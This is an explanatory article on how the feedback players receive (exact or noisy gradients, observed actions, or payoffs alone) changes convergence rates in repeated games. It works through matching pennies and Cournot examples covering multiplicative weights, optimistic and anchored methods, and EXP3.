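# Learning in games from gradients or from payoffs alone: how feedback changes convergence

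## What do learning players see, and what does it mean for them to converge?

Learning in games is the study of what happens when several decision-makers, called players, interact repeatedly in the same situation and each adjusts its behaviour based on what happened before. Players may be firms setting prices, drivers choosing routes, bidders in an auction, or computer programs that learn poker by playing against copies of themselves. What each player earns depends on what the others do, and because the others are learning too, its best choice can change over time. Play may settle into a stable pattern, called an equilibrium, or it may cycle indefinitely.

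Whether play settles, and how quickly, depends a good deal on what each player learns after a round. A driver with a navigation app can see how long the other routes would have taken, while a bidder who loses an auction may learn only that the bid lost. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how fast play converges in both situations and in several between them. In theory, the difference can be a hundred rounds versus a hundred million. The terms need careful definition because their use is inconsistent. "Bandit feedback" refers to two quite different things, and "uncoupled" has at least three meanings.

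### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which maps everyone's actions to a number the player wants to maximize. In a repeated game, the same players face the same payoff functions in every round. Learning theorists usually assume that the players do not know these functions at the start.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The second player's payoff is the negative of the first's, so the game is zero-sum. A predictable player loses, so both have reason to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which a player draws its action. Suppose the first player uses (0.6, 0.4), meaning heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4, and the second uses (0.7, 0.3). The coins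 match with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the first player expects 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 per round and the second expects −0.08.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The two strategies above do not form a Nash equilibrium. The first player could gain 0.32 by always showing heads, which would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second could gain 0.28 by always showing tails, which would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The only equilibrium is for both players to use (0.5, 0.5).

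The sum of those possible gains is called the duality gap, or exploitability, and here it is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.6. The gap is zero exactly when the players are at an equilibrium, and it can reach 2 when payoffs run from −1 to 1. In matching pennies, the gap is twice the sum of how far each player's probability of heads is from one half.

### The payoff gradient

Some games have a continuum of actions. In one example of Cournot competition, two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂ to produce, and each unit earns 12 minus their total output. The first firm's profit is x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂), and at the equilibrium each firm produces 4 and earns 16.

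A player's payoff gradient is the rate at which its payoff changes as it changes its own action, with everyone else's held fixed. For the first firm, that is 12 − 2x₁ − x₂. If both firms produce 6, the gradient is −6, so the firm should cut output. Its profit is 0, which by itself does not show whether to raise or lower output.

There is nothing between heads and tails, so a gradient makes sense only for the mixed strategy, not for the coin itself. Let p and q be the first player's probabilities of heads and tails. Against (0.7, 0.3), heads earns 0.4 on average and tails earns −0.4, so the expected payoff is 0.4p − 0.4q. Its gradient is the list of coefficients, (0.4, −0.4). Mertikopoulos and Zhou note in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (2016) that in every finite game, a player's payoff gradient is the list of the expected payoffs of all its actions,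 given what the others are doing. A player who sees its gradient therefore has the same information as one who sees what every action would have earned on average.

### From the whole gradient down to a single number

Suppose the two players keep the strategies (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3), and in one round the first player's coin shows heads and the second's shows tails. The form of feedback determines what the first player learns from this round.

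| Feedback | What the first player learns |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Noisy gradient | (−1, +1) |
| Payoff plus actions | heads against tails paid −1 |
| Payoff only, value of the mixed strategy | 0.08 |
| Payoff only, one sampled action | −1 |

Exact gradient feedback is a lot to ask for. It depends on the opponent's probabilities, and nobody at a real table displays those.

Noisy gradient feedback requires only an estimate of the gradient that is right on average and has bounded variance. The version in the table comes from *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021), where an oracle gives each player the payoff that each of its actions would have had against the actions the others took. When the second player shows tails, the first player's payoff is −1 for heads and +1 for tails. When the second player shows heads, these payoffs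 are reversed. Since the second player shows heads seven times in ten, the payoffs for heads and tails average (0.4, −0.4). The paper gives navigation apps as a real-life example of such an oracle. For auctions and online advertising, Giannou et al. see no obvious way for a player to estimate the payoffs of actions it did not take.

With payoff-plus-actions feedback, the player sees one cell of the payoff table per round. Once it has visited all four cells, it can work out what payoff the other side of the coin would have given. If payoffs are noisy, it has to visit each cell many times. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists settings where this feedback is realistic: a company can see its competitors' prices, a bidder can see the winning bid, and a defender can see which targets an attacker probed. Auctions are therefore on both lists,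 and which one a given auction belongs on depends on what the auctioneer publishes.

With payoff-only feedback, a player sees only its own action and the payoff it received. The learner does not know the rules of matching pennies. If it did, it could work out the opponent's coin from its payoff, and the last row of the table would be equivalent to the third. To estimate that heads is worth 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1, it has to play heads about 84 times. If it plays heads 60% of the time, that takes about 140 rounds, and the estimate is only good if the opponent's strategy stays fixed during those rounds.

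The ranking from richest to poorest feedback is rough, because a noisy gradient gives information about actions the player never tried but need not reveal what the opponent did. In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a learner that sees payoffs and actions "informed" and one that sees only payoffs "uninformed".

### Two things called bandit feedback

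Payoff-only feedback is usually called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler in front of a row of slot machines learns only what the chosen machine pays. In a game with continuous actions, a player with bandit feedback sees only the value of its payoff function at the point it chose. For example, the firm produces 6 and sees a profit of 0. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) study this case in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*.

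We can treat a finite game as a continuous one in which the chosen point is the mixed strategy. The value at that point is 0.08, the average over all the ways both coins could land, but a player who tosses a coin sees only +1 or −1.

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, call the mixed-strategy value "standard bandit feedback" and the sampled payoff a variant of it. Most work on matrix games (finite two-player games, whose payoffs fit in a table) uses "bandit feedback" to mean the sampled payoff. Maiti and colleagues describe the two as "fundamentally different" and warn against comparing results directly. In the coin game, if the opponent holds still, a player who sees mixed-strategy values can read 0.08 at (0.6, 0.4), move to (0.7, 0.3), read 0.16, and work out exactly how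 much better heads is than tails. The player could learn almost nothing about that difference from two sampled payoffs of ±1. But a sampled payoff belongs to one known action, whereas 0.08 averages the payoffs of both actions, and the player has to separate them. Neither kind of feedback is a weaker version of the other, so a rate for one does not automatically apply to the other.

### What players may know about each other

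Learning rules also differ in how far they may depend on the other players. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call learning uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the others' payoff functions. The adjustments may depend on everybody's current strategies, because what others do, they remark, "is much easier to observe than why they do it". They prove that no uncoupled rule in the smooth class they consider reaches equilibrium in every game. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, considers completely uncoupled play, in which a player knows only its own action set and its own past actions and payoffs. This is the same as payoff-only feedback.

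Machine-learning researchers have since narrowed the definition of "uncoupled". Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, count an algorithm as uncoupled only if the players neither communicate nor observe each other's actions. Maiti and colleagues also hide the size of the opponent's action set. A learner with payoff-plus-actions feedback is therefore uncoupled by Hart and Mas-Colell's definition but not by that of Fiegel and colleagues. Fiegel and colleagues concede that a player could in principle still pass messages through its choice of strategies, which affect the opponent's payoffs.

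### Regret, and why the average can mislead

A player's regret is the payoff it would have received from its best fixed action in hindsight, minus the payoff it did receive. If two players in matching pennies play (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3) for 100 rounds, the first expects to earn 8 where constant heads would have earned 40, so its regret is 32. The second player's regret is 28. Nash regret, a less demanding measure for zero-sum games, replaces the payoff of the best fixed action with the value of the game at equilibrium, which is 0 for matching pennies. The first player's Nash regret is −8, because it did better than equilibrium play guarantees, and the second player's is 8.

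A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, so regret per round shrinks to zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states that in a two-player zero-sum game, the duality gap of the players' time-averaged strategies exactly equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. In the example, the gap is (32 + 28) / 100 = 0.6. If both players use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies therefore approach equilibrium, which is called average-iterate convergence.

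It says very little about what the players are doing on any given day. Imagine the following loop, in which the first player tries to match and the second tries to get away:

| Round | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After four rounds, both averages are exactly one half and both regrets are zero, so the players have converged by every measure so far. But the duality gap in each single round is 1.6 out of a possible 2, and this cycle can repeat forever. Cai and colleagues note that many standard learning algorithms cycle, or even behave chaotically, in simple two-player zero-sum games.

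Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property. It means that the strategies actually played in round T approach equilibrium as T grows, which rules out the loop. Mertikopoulos and Zhou stress that this is the property that matters for players who earn their payoffs as they learn. It also removes the need to average many strategies, which Fiegel and colleagues point out nobody quite knows how to do when a neural network represents the strategy.

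Some last-iterate results hold only for a final round chosen in advance. Cai and colleagues show that such a result can mean little, because a player could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds, cycling throughout, and then play the average in the last round. They ask for an any-time guarantee, which holds at every round without the player knowing when the game will stop.

### Expected error and high probability

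Learners randomise, so the same algorithm can end up in different places on different runs of the same game. Convergence in expectation means the error is small on average over runs. This does not rule out a large error in a particular run. For example, an algorithm that reaches equilibrium in 99 runs out of 100 and misses by a gap of 1 in the other has an expected gap of only 0.01.

Some results "in expectation" are even weaker. Maiti and colleagues use the phrase for results about the average strategy across runs. Half the runs could end with each player showing heads with probability 0.9, and the other half with each showing tails with probability 0.9. The average strategy would then be an equilibrium, even though no single run ended near one.

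A high-probability guarantee applies to the individual run the players are in. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, gives a recent one for payoff-plus-actions feedback. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap stays below C · √(d/t) · (log(dt/δ))^(3/2) at every round t simultaneously, where δ is the tolerated failure probability, d is the number of actions per player and C is a constant. Because δ appears only inside the logarithm, the bound grows slowly as δ shrinks. In other settings, requiring high probability can slow the convergence rate itself. For payoff-only learners in zero-sum games, according to Hait and colleagues, the best achievable last-iterate rate is T^(-1/3) in expectation and T^(-1/4) with high probability.

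### Monotone games

Most positive results about convergence assume some structure in the game, usually monotonicity. A game is monotone if, for any two action profiles, the change in each player's payoff gradient times the change in its own action, summed over players, is never positive. With a single player, this means that the slope of the payoff never rises as the action increases, so the payoff is concave.

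The two firms satisfy it. Going from (4, 4) to (6, 6), each firm's gradient falls from 0 to −6 while its output rises by 2, for a total of −24. A game is strongly monotone when, for every pair of profiles, this total is at most some fixed negative constant times the squared distance between them. For the firms the constant is −1, and the squared distance here is 8, so the total of −24 is well below the limit of −8. A strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium, and the gradients always pull play back towards it, more strongly the further away play is.

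Matching pennies is monotone by the narrowest margin. Going from equilibrium to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3), the first player contributes +0.08 and the second −0.08, and the total is exactly 0, as it is for any two profiles of any two-player zero-sum matrix game. So the gradients pull play neither in nor out, which is why it so easily goes in circles. (Bravo and colleagues, among others, reserve "monotone" for games where the total is strictly negative, a definition that shuts matching pennies out.)

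### How to read a rate

A rate of T^(-a) means that after T rounds the error is at most a constant times T^(-a), sometimes multiplied by logarithmic factors. An upper bound guarantees such a rate for one algorithm. A lower bound shows that no algorithm with the same feedback can do better on every game of the class. If the constant is 1, reaching an error of ε takes ε^(-1/a) rounds, so when ε is small, a small difference in a greatly changes the number of rounds.

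| Rate | Rounds for an error of 0.01 | At one round per second |
|---|---|---|
| T^(-1) | 100 | under two minutes |
| T^(-1/2) | 10,000 | just under three hours |
| T^(-1/4) | 100,000,000 | a little over three years |

The constant in a convergence rate can depend on the number of actions per player, d, and can matter as much as the exponent. Hait and colleagues and Zhang both prove a rate of T^(-1/2) for payoff-plus-actions feedback, but in Zhang's comparison the number of rounds needed grows as d⁴ for Hait and colleagues' algorithm and as d for Zhang's. With ten actions per player and an error of 0.01, that is 100 million rounds against 100,000, leaving out other constants and logarithms.

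Comparing exponents requires checking how each paper measures error, because some bound the duality gap and others the squared distance to equilibrium. Bravo and colleagues prove a rate of T^(-1/3) for the expected squared distance. Bringing players within a typical distance of 0.01 means a squared distance of 0.0001, which takes about a trillion rounds. Applying the rate to the distance itself would wrongly suggest a million. *The Harder Path* gives another example, in which *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) reaches T^(-1/4) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In general, that yields only T^(-1/8) for the duality gap.

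*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) makes a good argument for preferring the gap in matrix games, because the gap measures what the players stand to gain, whereas distances between probability distributions have no strategic meaning. But the relationship between the two measures varies from game to game. If each player in matching pennies is off by 0.1 in its probability of heads, the gap is 0.4. If each firm overproduces by 0.1, either one could gain 0.0225 by switching to its best quantity, so the gap is 0.045. When the errors shrink to 0.01, the gap in matching pennies falls to 0.04, a tenth of its previous value, while the firms' gap falls to 0.00045, a hundredth of its previous value.

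## How fast do players converge when they see their payoff gradient?

A player who sees what each of its actions would have earned can shift probability towards the better ones. The standard rule for doing so is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge or exponential weights. After round t, the player multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(η·uₜ(a)), where uₜ(a) is the payoff of action a and η is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

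xₜ₊₁(a) ∝ xₜ(a) · exp(η · uₜ(a))

If the players in matching pennies again start from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3), the first player's gradient is (0.4, −0.4). With η = 0.5, the first player multiplies the probability of heads by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and that of tails by e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. After rescaling, the new probability of heads is 0.69.

### Why the average converges at T^(-1/2)

The regret of multiplicative weights has a short proof. Let payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and let each of the d actions start with weight 1. Suppose the player lets the weights grow without rescaling them and plays each action in proportion to its weight. In each round the total weight grows by a factor of at most exp(η·m + η²/2), where m is the player's expected payoff in that round. But the total can never be smaller than the weight of the best fixed action, which is exp(η·B) if that action would have earned B overall.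 Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

regret ≤ (ln d)/η + ηT/2.

A small η makes the player slow to leave bad actions, which increases the first term, while a large η makes it overreact to each round, which increases the second. The sum is smallest when η = √(2 ln d / T), which gives a regret of at most √(2T ln d).

In a zero-sum game, the duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T, which is at most √(8 ln d / T). The average strategies therefore converge at a rate of T^(-1/2). With two actions per player, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 55,000 rounds. The proof assumes nothing about the opponent, and no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √T against an arbitrary opponent.

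### What the players actually do

The table shows both players using multiplicative weights with η = 0.5 and exact gradients. The step size is unusually large so that one full cycle fits into 16 rounds.

| Round | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.18 |
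| 13 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The first player follows the second towards heads, the second moves to tails, and the first follows again. After 16 rounds they are back on the side where they began, but further from equilibrium. Their averages over those rounds are 0.43 and 0.52, with a gap of only 0.18.

The spiral widens because the gradients push play along the edge of a circle, and a straight step in that direction ends slightly outside it. Smaller steps make the cycles longer and the widening slower, but they do not bring play inwards. Play also fails to converge under other learning rules and in other games. *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 proof that follow-the-regularized-leader, the family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, orbits the equilibrium forever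 in zero-sum games even though its averages converge. *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (2026) gives a monotone problem on which the simple gradient methods it studies fail to converge in the last iterate, whatever the step-size schedule.

### Using the last gradient as a forecast

Multiplicative weights prepares for an arbitrary opponent. In a game between two learners, the opponent is itself taking small steps, so its strategy next round will be close to its strategy this round. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, exploit this by counting the latest payoffs twice:

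xₜ₊₁(a) ∝ exp(η · (u₁(a) + … + uₜ(a) + uₜ(a)))

The extra uₜ(a) is a forecast of the payoff in the coming round. After that round, the player replaces the forecast with the observed payoff. The net change from one round to the next is therefore η·(2uₜ − uₜ₋₁), or η times the sum of the current gradient and its most recent change. Learning theorists call this optimism, even when the forecast payoff is low.

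Starting from the same strategies as before, heads is worth 0.40 to the first player in round 1 and 0.22 in round 2, because the second player has begun to move away from it. The optimistic player extrapolates that decline and acts as if heads were worth 2 × 0.22 − 0.40 = 0.04. It raises its chance of heads from 0.77 to 0.78, where the plain rule would have raised it to 0.81. Reacting earlier is enough to make the strategies spiral inward instead of outward. The gap falls from 0.75 in round 4 to 0.40 in round 7, 0.26 in round 10 and 0.05 in round 16.

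### Why optimism gives T^(-1)

In a two-player matrix game, a player's gradient depends only on the other player's strategy. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, for example, if the second player changes its chance of heads by 0.01, the first player's expected payoffs for heads and tails each change by 0.02. So if both players change their strategies slowly, their gradients also change slowly, and each round's gradient is a good forecast of the next.

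Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, turned this into a bound on each player's regret:

regret ≤ (ln d)/η + η · Σ(change in own gradient)² − (1/(4η)) · Σ(change in own strategy)²

The change in gradient is the largest change in any action's payoff from one round to the next, and the change in strategy is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The first term is, as before, the regret from starting with no knowledge of the payoffs. The second is the regret from forecasting errors, and it replaces the ηT/2 term of plain multiplicative weights. The third is negative, so a player whose strategy changes a lot has less regret than the sum of the first two terms.

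When the two bounds are added, the second player's movement affects the sum in two ways. It causes the first player's forecasting errors, which add at most η times the squared movement, and the second player's own negative term subtracts 1/(4η) times the squared movement. If η is at most 1/2, the subtraction is at least as large as the addition, and the same holds with the players exchanged. The combined regret is then at most 2(ln d)/η, which is 4 ln d for η = 1/2. This bound does not grow with T, so the gap of the average strategies is at most about 4 ln d / T. With two actions, a gap of 0.01 takes about 280 rounds instead of 55,000.

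Without the negative term, slow movement of about η per round guarantees players only regret of order 1/η + η³T. The best choice of η makes this T^(1/4), or T^(-3/4) per round. Syrgkanis and colleagues prove that rate for each player in games with any number of players.

A player who trusts its forecasts could be easy to exploit, so Rakhlin and Sridharan use a version that adapts its step size to how well the forecasts have worked. If both players use it, their average strategies converge at rate T^(-1), up to a logarithmic factor. If the opponent does something else, the player's regret is still of order √T, again up to a logarithmic factor. Neither player needs to know whether the other is cooperating. Syrgkanis and colleagues show that the players can also run different algorithms, as long as each satisfies a bound of the form above.

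Players need to know the scale of the payoffs, because the step-size condition η ≤ 1/2 assumes payoffs between −1 and 1. If the payoffs were in cents and the players thought they were in dollars, the step would be a hundred times too large. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this requirement. Its players set the step size from how much the gradients have changed so far, and their average strategies converge at a rate of (payoff range) · (ln d)/T, where d is the number of actions. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant leaves the players' choices unchanged. Earlier methods that didn't need the scale either converged at the slower T^(-1/2) rate or had a constant that could be arbitrarily large in some games. In the main version of the new method, players have to share the gradients they observe, because each player's step size depends on its opponent's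 gradients. The paper also gives a version that doesn't require sharing.

### Last-iterate rates with exact gradients

In strongly monotone games, the easy case, even plain gradient ascent converges. Suppose each of the two firms from the Cournot example starts at an output of 6 and changes its output by 0.2 times its gradient each round. Their outputs fall to 4.8, then 4.32, then 4.13, and the distance to the equilibrium output of 4 shrinks by a factor of 0.4 every round. After six rounds they are within 0.01 of equilibrium. Mathematicians call this a linear rate because the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, so each further decimal place takes the same number of rounds.

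In merely monotone games, such as matching pennies, plain gradient ascent fails, and optimism is one fix. The optimistic gradient method applies the same forecast to gradient ascent, so a player moves by η·(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁), where gₜ is its gradient in round t. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) proved in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that, with a constant step, the strategies actually played converge at a rate of T^(-1/2) in every smooth monotone game with unbounded action sets. A game is smooth if its gradients change at most in proportion to changes in the actions. The proof shows that the gradients must have been small, of order T^(-1/2), in some round, and that they can grow by at most a constant factor after that. Later work extended the rate to bounded action sets, which include mixed strategies.

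The average of the players' choices under the same method converges at T^(-1), faster than the T^(-1/2) rate of the choices themselves. The choices converge more slowly because of games with small stakes. If the players choose numbers x and y, and the first wins σxy from the second, each optimistic step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about 1 − η²σ²/2. When σ = 1/(η√T), the players have covered only about 40% of the distance after T rounds, and since the gap is proportional to σ times the distance, it is still of order T^(-1/2). Golowich and colleagues prove that no method that applies one fixed linear rule to its last few points can do better on all monotone games. In any single game, σ is fixed and the error eventually shrinks at a linear rate, but that rate depends on the game and can be extremely slow.

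Converging faster than T^(-1/2) requires an update rule that changes over time. In *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, Cai and Zheng (2023) modify the optimistic gradient method so that in round t it also pulls the player 1/(t + 1) of the way back to their starting point. Optimization researchers call this anchoring, or Halpern iteration. The strategies played then converge at a rate of T^(-1), and lower bounds for convex-concave problems show that no gradient-based method can be faster in general.

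Pulling players back toward their starting points helps them converge, and Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*. A gradient step with a pull is the same as an ordinary gradient step in a slightly different game, in which each player is also penalized for being far from its starting point. The penalty makes the game strongly monotone, so the gradients push players inward as well as sideways. As the pull fades, the altered game turns back into the original one. Cai and Zheng point out that if the pull fades too slowly, the player has too much regret against hostile opponents, and if it fades too quickly, convergence slows down. Anchoring can also work without optimism, and *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) improves on a 2019 guarantee for that simpler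 method.

Players using Cai and Zheng's algorithm keep their regret at order √T against arbitrary opponents, a guarantee the older extragradient method lacks. Extragradient converges at T^(-1/2), but it needs a second gradient at a point nobody played. A player could get that gradient by using every other round as a probe, but Golowich and colleagues show that the player's regret against a hostile opponent can then grow in proportion to T.

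Optimistic multiplicative weights does very well on average but has no such last-iterate guarantee. Cai and colleagues report a 2024 result that its last iterate can be arbitrarily slow. However long one waits, there is a two-player zero-sum game in which play is still a fixed distance from equilibrium. This is compatible with proofs that it converges in each game with a unique equilibrium, even at a linear rate, because the constants in those proofs depend on the game. The formula suggests that the slowness arises because the exponent contains the sum of all past payoffs, so an action that did badly for a thousand rounds needs a comparable run of good rounds before the player seriously tries it again. Cai and colleagues get around this by converting average-iterate guarantees into last-iterate ones, which gives a variant of the algorithm a last-iterate rate of (ln d)/T.

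### What noise costs in strongly monotone games

All of these last-iterate rates assume exact gradients. Noise alone changes them a great deal.

If random errors with variance 1 disturb each firm's gradient and the firms keep their step of 0.2, their outputs no longer settle at 4 but wander around it indefinitely, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. To converge, the firms have to shrink their steps roughly in proportion to 1/t, so that later gradients average out the errors in earlier ones. Lin and colleagues report that, in strongly monotone games, the squared distance from equilibrium then falls at a rate of 1/T. If the constant in that rate is 1, getting within a typical distance of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds, whereas the firms with exact gradients needed six.

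Lin and colleagues object to shrinking steps as a model of human behaviour because a player who uses them gives less and less weight to new information, whereas economists usually assume that people discount the past. They show that players can converge with constant steps in some games if the noise shrinks to zero along with the gradients. If the noise persists, players who use constant steps never settle.

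### What noise costs in monotone games

Noise impairs convergence more in merely monotone games. Zheng, Li and So (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that optimistic gradient and extragradient may fail to converge under noise, even in games as simple as σxy.

In a strongly monotone game, a step of size η pulls play towards equilibrium by an amount proportional to η, while noise adds variance proportional to η², so smaller steps leave the players less scattered. In the game σxy, the pull of an optimistic step is only of order η². Smaller steps therefore weaken the pull as much as the noise, and the players remain just as scattered.

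Zheng and colleagues respond by subtracting a penalty from each player's payoff, equal to τ/2 times the square of the player's own action, which makes the game strongly monotone with constant τ. The squared distance to the new game's equilibrium after T noisy rounds is of order 1/(τ²T), so the distance is of order 1/(τ√T). But the penalty also shifts the equilibrium slightly and adds an error of order τ to the gap. A larger τ therefore reduces the error from noise but increases the error from the penalty. The two errors are equal when τ = T^(-1/4), and both are then of order T^(-1/4).

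This is a large improvement on what was known in 2024. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) also uses a penalty, but on each player's distance from an anchor strategy, which the player periodically resets to its current strategy. With exact gradients, the players can reset their anchors often, at intervals that grow only with the logarithm of T, and the rate is about T^(-1). With noisy gradients, they have to keep each anchor for about T^(6/7) rounds to average out the noise. That leaves time for only about T^(1/7) resets, and the rate falls to T^(-1/7). The group's previous method achieved T^(-1/2) with exact gradients and T^(-1/10) with noisy ones.

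Zheng and colleagues' T^(-1/4) rate holds only for a final round chosen in advance, because τ depends on T. When the players do not know how long the game will last, they have to reduce τ as they go. The equilibrium they are approaching then keeps moving, and the guarantee drops to T^(-1/5). Ito, Tsuchiya, Ariu and Abe arrived at the same two rates in 2026, which made it look as if not knowing the horizon really does slow convergence.

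*Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026) shows that players who see noisy gradients can approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(-1/4) without knowing when the game will end. Their method uses one noisy gradient per round, a pull towards the starting point that fades like 1/t, and steps that shrink like t^(-3/4). Dividing the pull by the step, as Sohrabi and colleagues do, gives a penalty of strength t^(-1/4), which is the best fixed strength for a game that ends in round t. The proof compares the players with imaginary ones who start at the same point and see exact gradients. The imaginary players approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(-1/4), and the real ones stay within a distance of order t^(-1/4) of them. Sohrabi and colleagues had used this comparison for unbounded action sets, and Kim and Alacaoglu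 extended it to bounded ones.

| Method | Last-iterate rate with noisy gradients | Rounds for an error of 0.01 | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe and colleagues | T^(-1/7) | 100 trillion | final round, fixed in advance |
| Zheng and colleagues | T^(-1/5) | 10 billion | every round |
| Zheng and colleagues | T^(-1/4) | 100 million | final round, fixed in advance |
| Kim and Alacaoglu | T^(-1/4) | 100 million | every round |

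The number of rounds leaves out constants and logarithms, as before. With exact gradients, the same calculation for Cai and Zheng's method gives 100.

In exchange for their guarantee, Kim and Alacaoglu accept a regret bound of order T^(3/4), which they acknowledge is worse than the achievable √T. Players who care about their payoffs along the way as well as where they end up might prefer a different algorithm.

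Players with noisy gradients can probably do better than T^(-1/4). Zheng and colleagues point out that averages reach T^(-1/2) under the same noise. Kim and Alacaoglu themselves reach T^(-1/2) in the last iterate if the algorithm may evaluate two different points under the same random error. This is possible when a computer solves an optimization problem, but not when players meet once per round. They also cite 2026 methods that use nested loops to reach comparable accuracy with ordinary noise, but without a guarantee in every round.

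## How can a player learn from its own payoffs alone, and what does the exploration cost?

The algorithms for noisy gradients work with any gradient estimate that is right on average and has bounded variance. A player who sees only its own payoff can build an estimate that is right on average, or nearly so, but the estimate's variance grows without limit as the player explores less.

### Estimating the payoffs of unplayed actions

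In a finite game, the player needs a number for every action but sees the payoff of only one. Let p(a) be the probability with which it plays action a, and u(a) the payoff that a would earn in this round. The importance-weighted estimate is

û(a) = u(a)/p(a) if the player plays a, and 0 if it doesn't.

The division makes up for all the rounds in which the player does something else. Since the player plays a with probability p(a), the estimate averages

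p(a) · u(a)/p(a) + (1 − p(a)) · 0 = u(a),

so it is unbiased for every action. In a game, this also requires the opponent to choose without seeing the player's draw. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) makes the condition explicit: given the history of play, the two draws are independent. The estimates then average to the player's payoff gradient.

In matching pennies, suppose again that the players use (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3). When the first player shows heads, its estimate for heads is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 if it wins and −1.67 if it loses, and its estimate for tails is 0. When it shows tails, its estimate for tails is 2.5 if it wins and −2.5 if it loses, and its estimate for heads is 0. Over many rounds the estimates average 0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails, which are their expected payoffs.

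The average of the squared estimate is p(a) · u(a)²/p(a)² = u(a)²/p(a), so the variance grows as one over the probability. With payoffs of ±1, the variance for heads is about 1.5 if the player shows heads 60% of the time and about 100 if it shows heads 1% of the time. Estimating the average payoff of heads with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 150 rounds at 60% and 10,000 at 1%. A player who saw the payoffs of both sides every round would need 84 rounds in either case.

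### EXP3

In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) use these estimates in multiplicative weights and call the resulting algorithm EXP3, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". In each round the player draws an action from its current probabilities, divides the payoff by that action's probability, and updates the weights as if the estimates were the true payoffs of all actions. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as converting bandit feedback into imaginary full information.

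EXP3 is easiest to follow with losses, so this example counts a lost round as 1 and a won round as 0. Suppose the first player's step size is η = 0.1. If it wins, which happens 54% of the time, its chance of heads stays at 0.60. If it shows heads and loses, the weight of heads is multiplied by exp(−0.1/0.6), and its chance of heads falls to 0.56. If it shows tails and loses, the weight of tails is multiplied by exp(−0.1/0.4), and its chance of heads rises to 0.66. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 0.609. A player who saw the expected losses of heads and tails would move to 0.610, so EXP3 makes nearly the same move on average, but its individual steps vary a lot.

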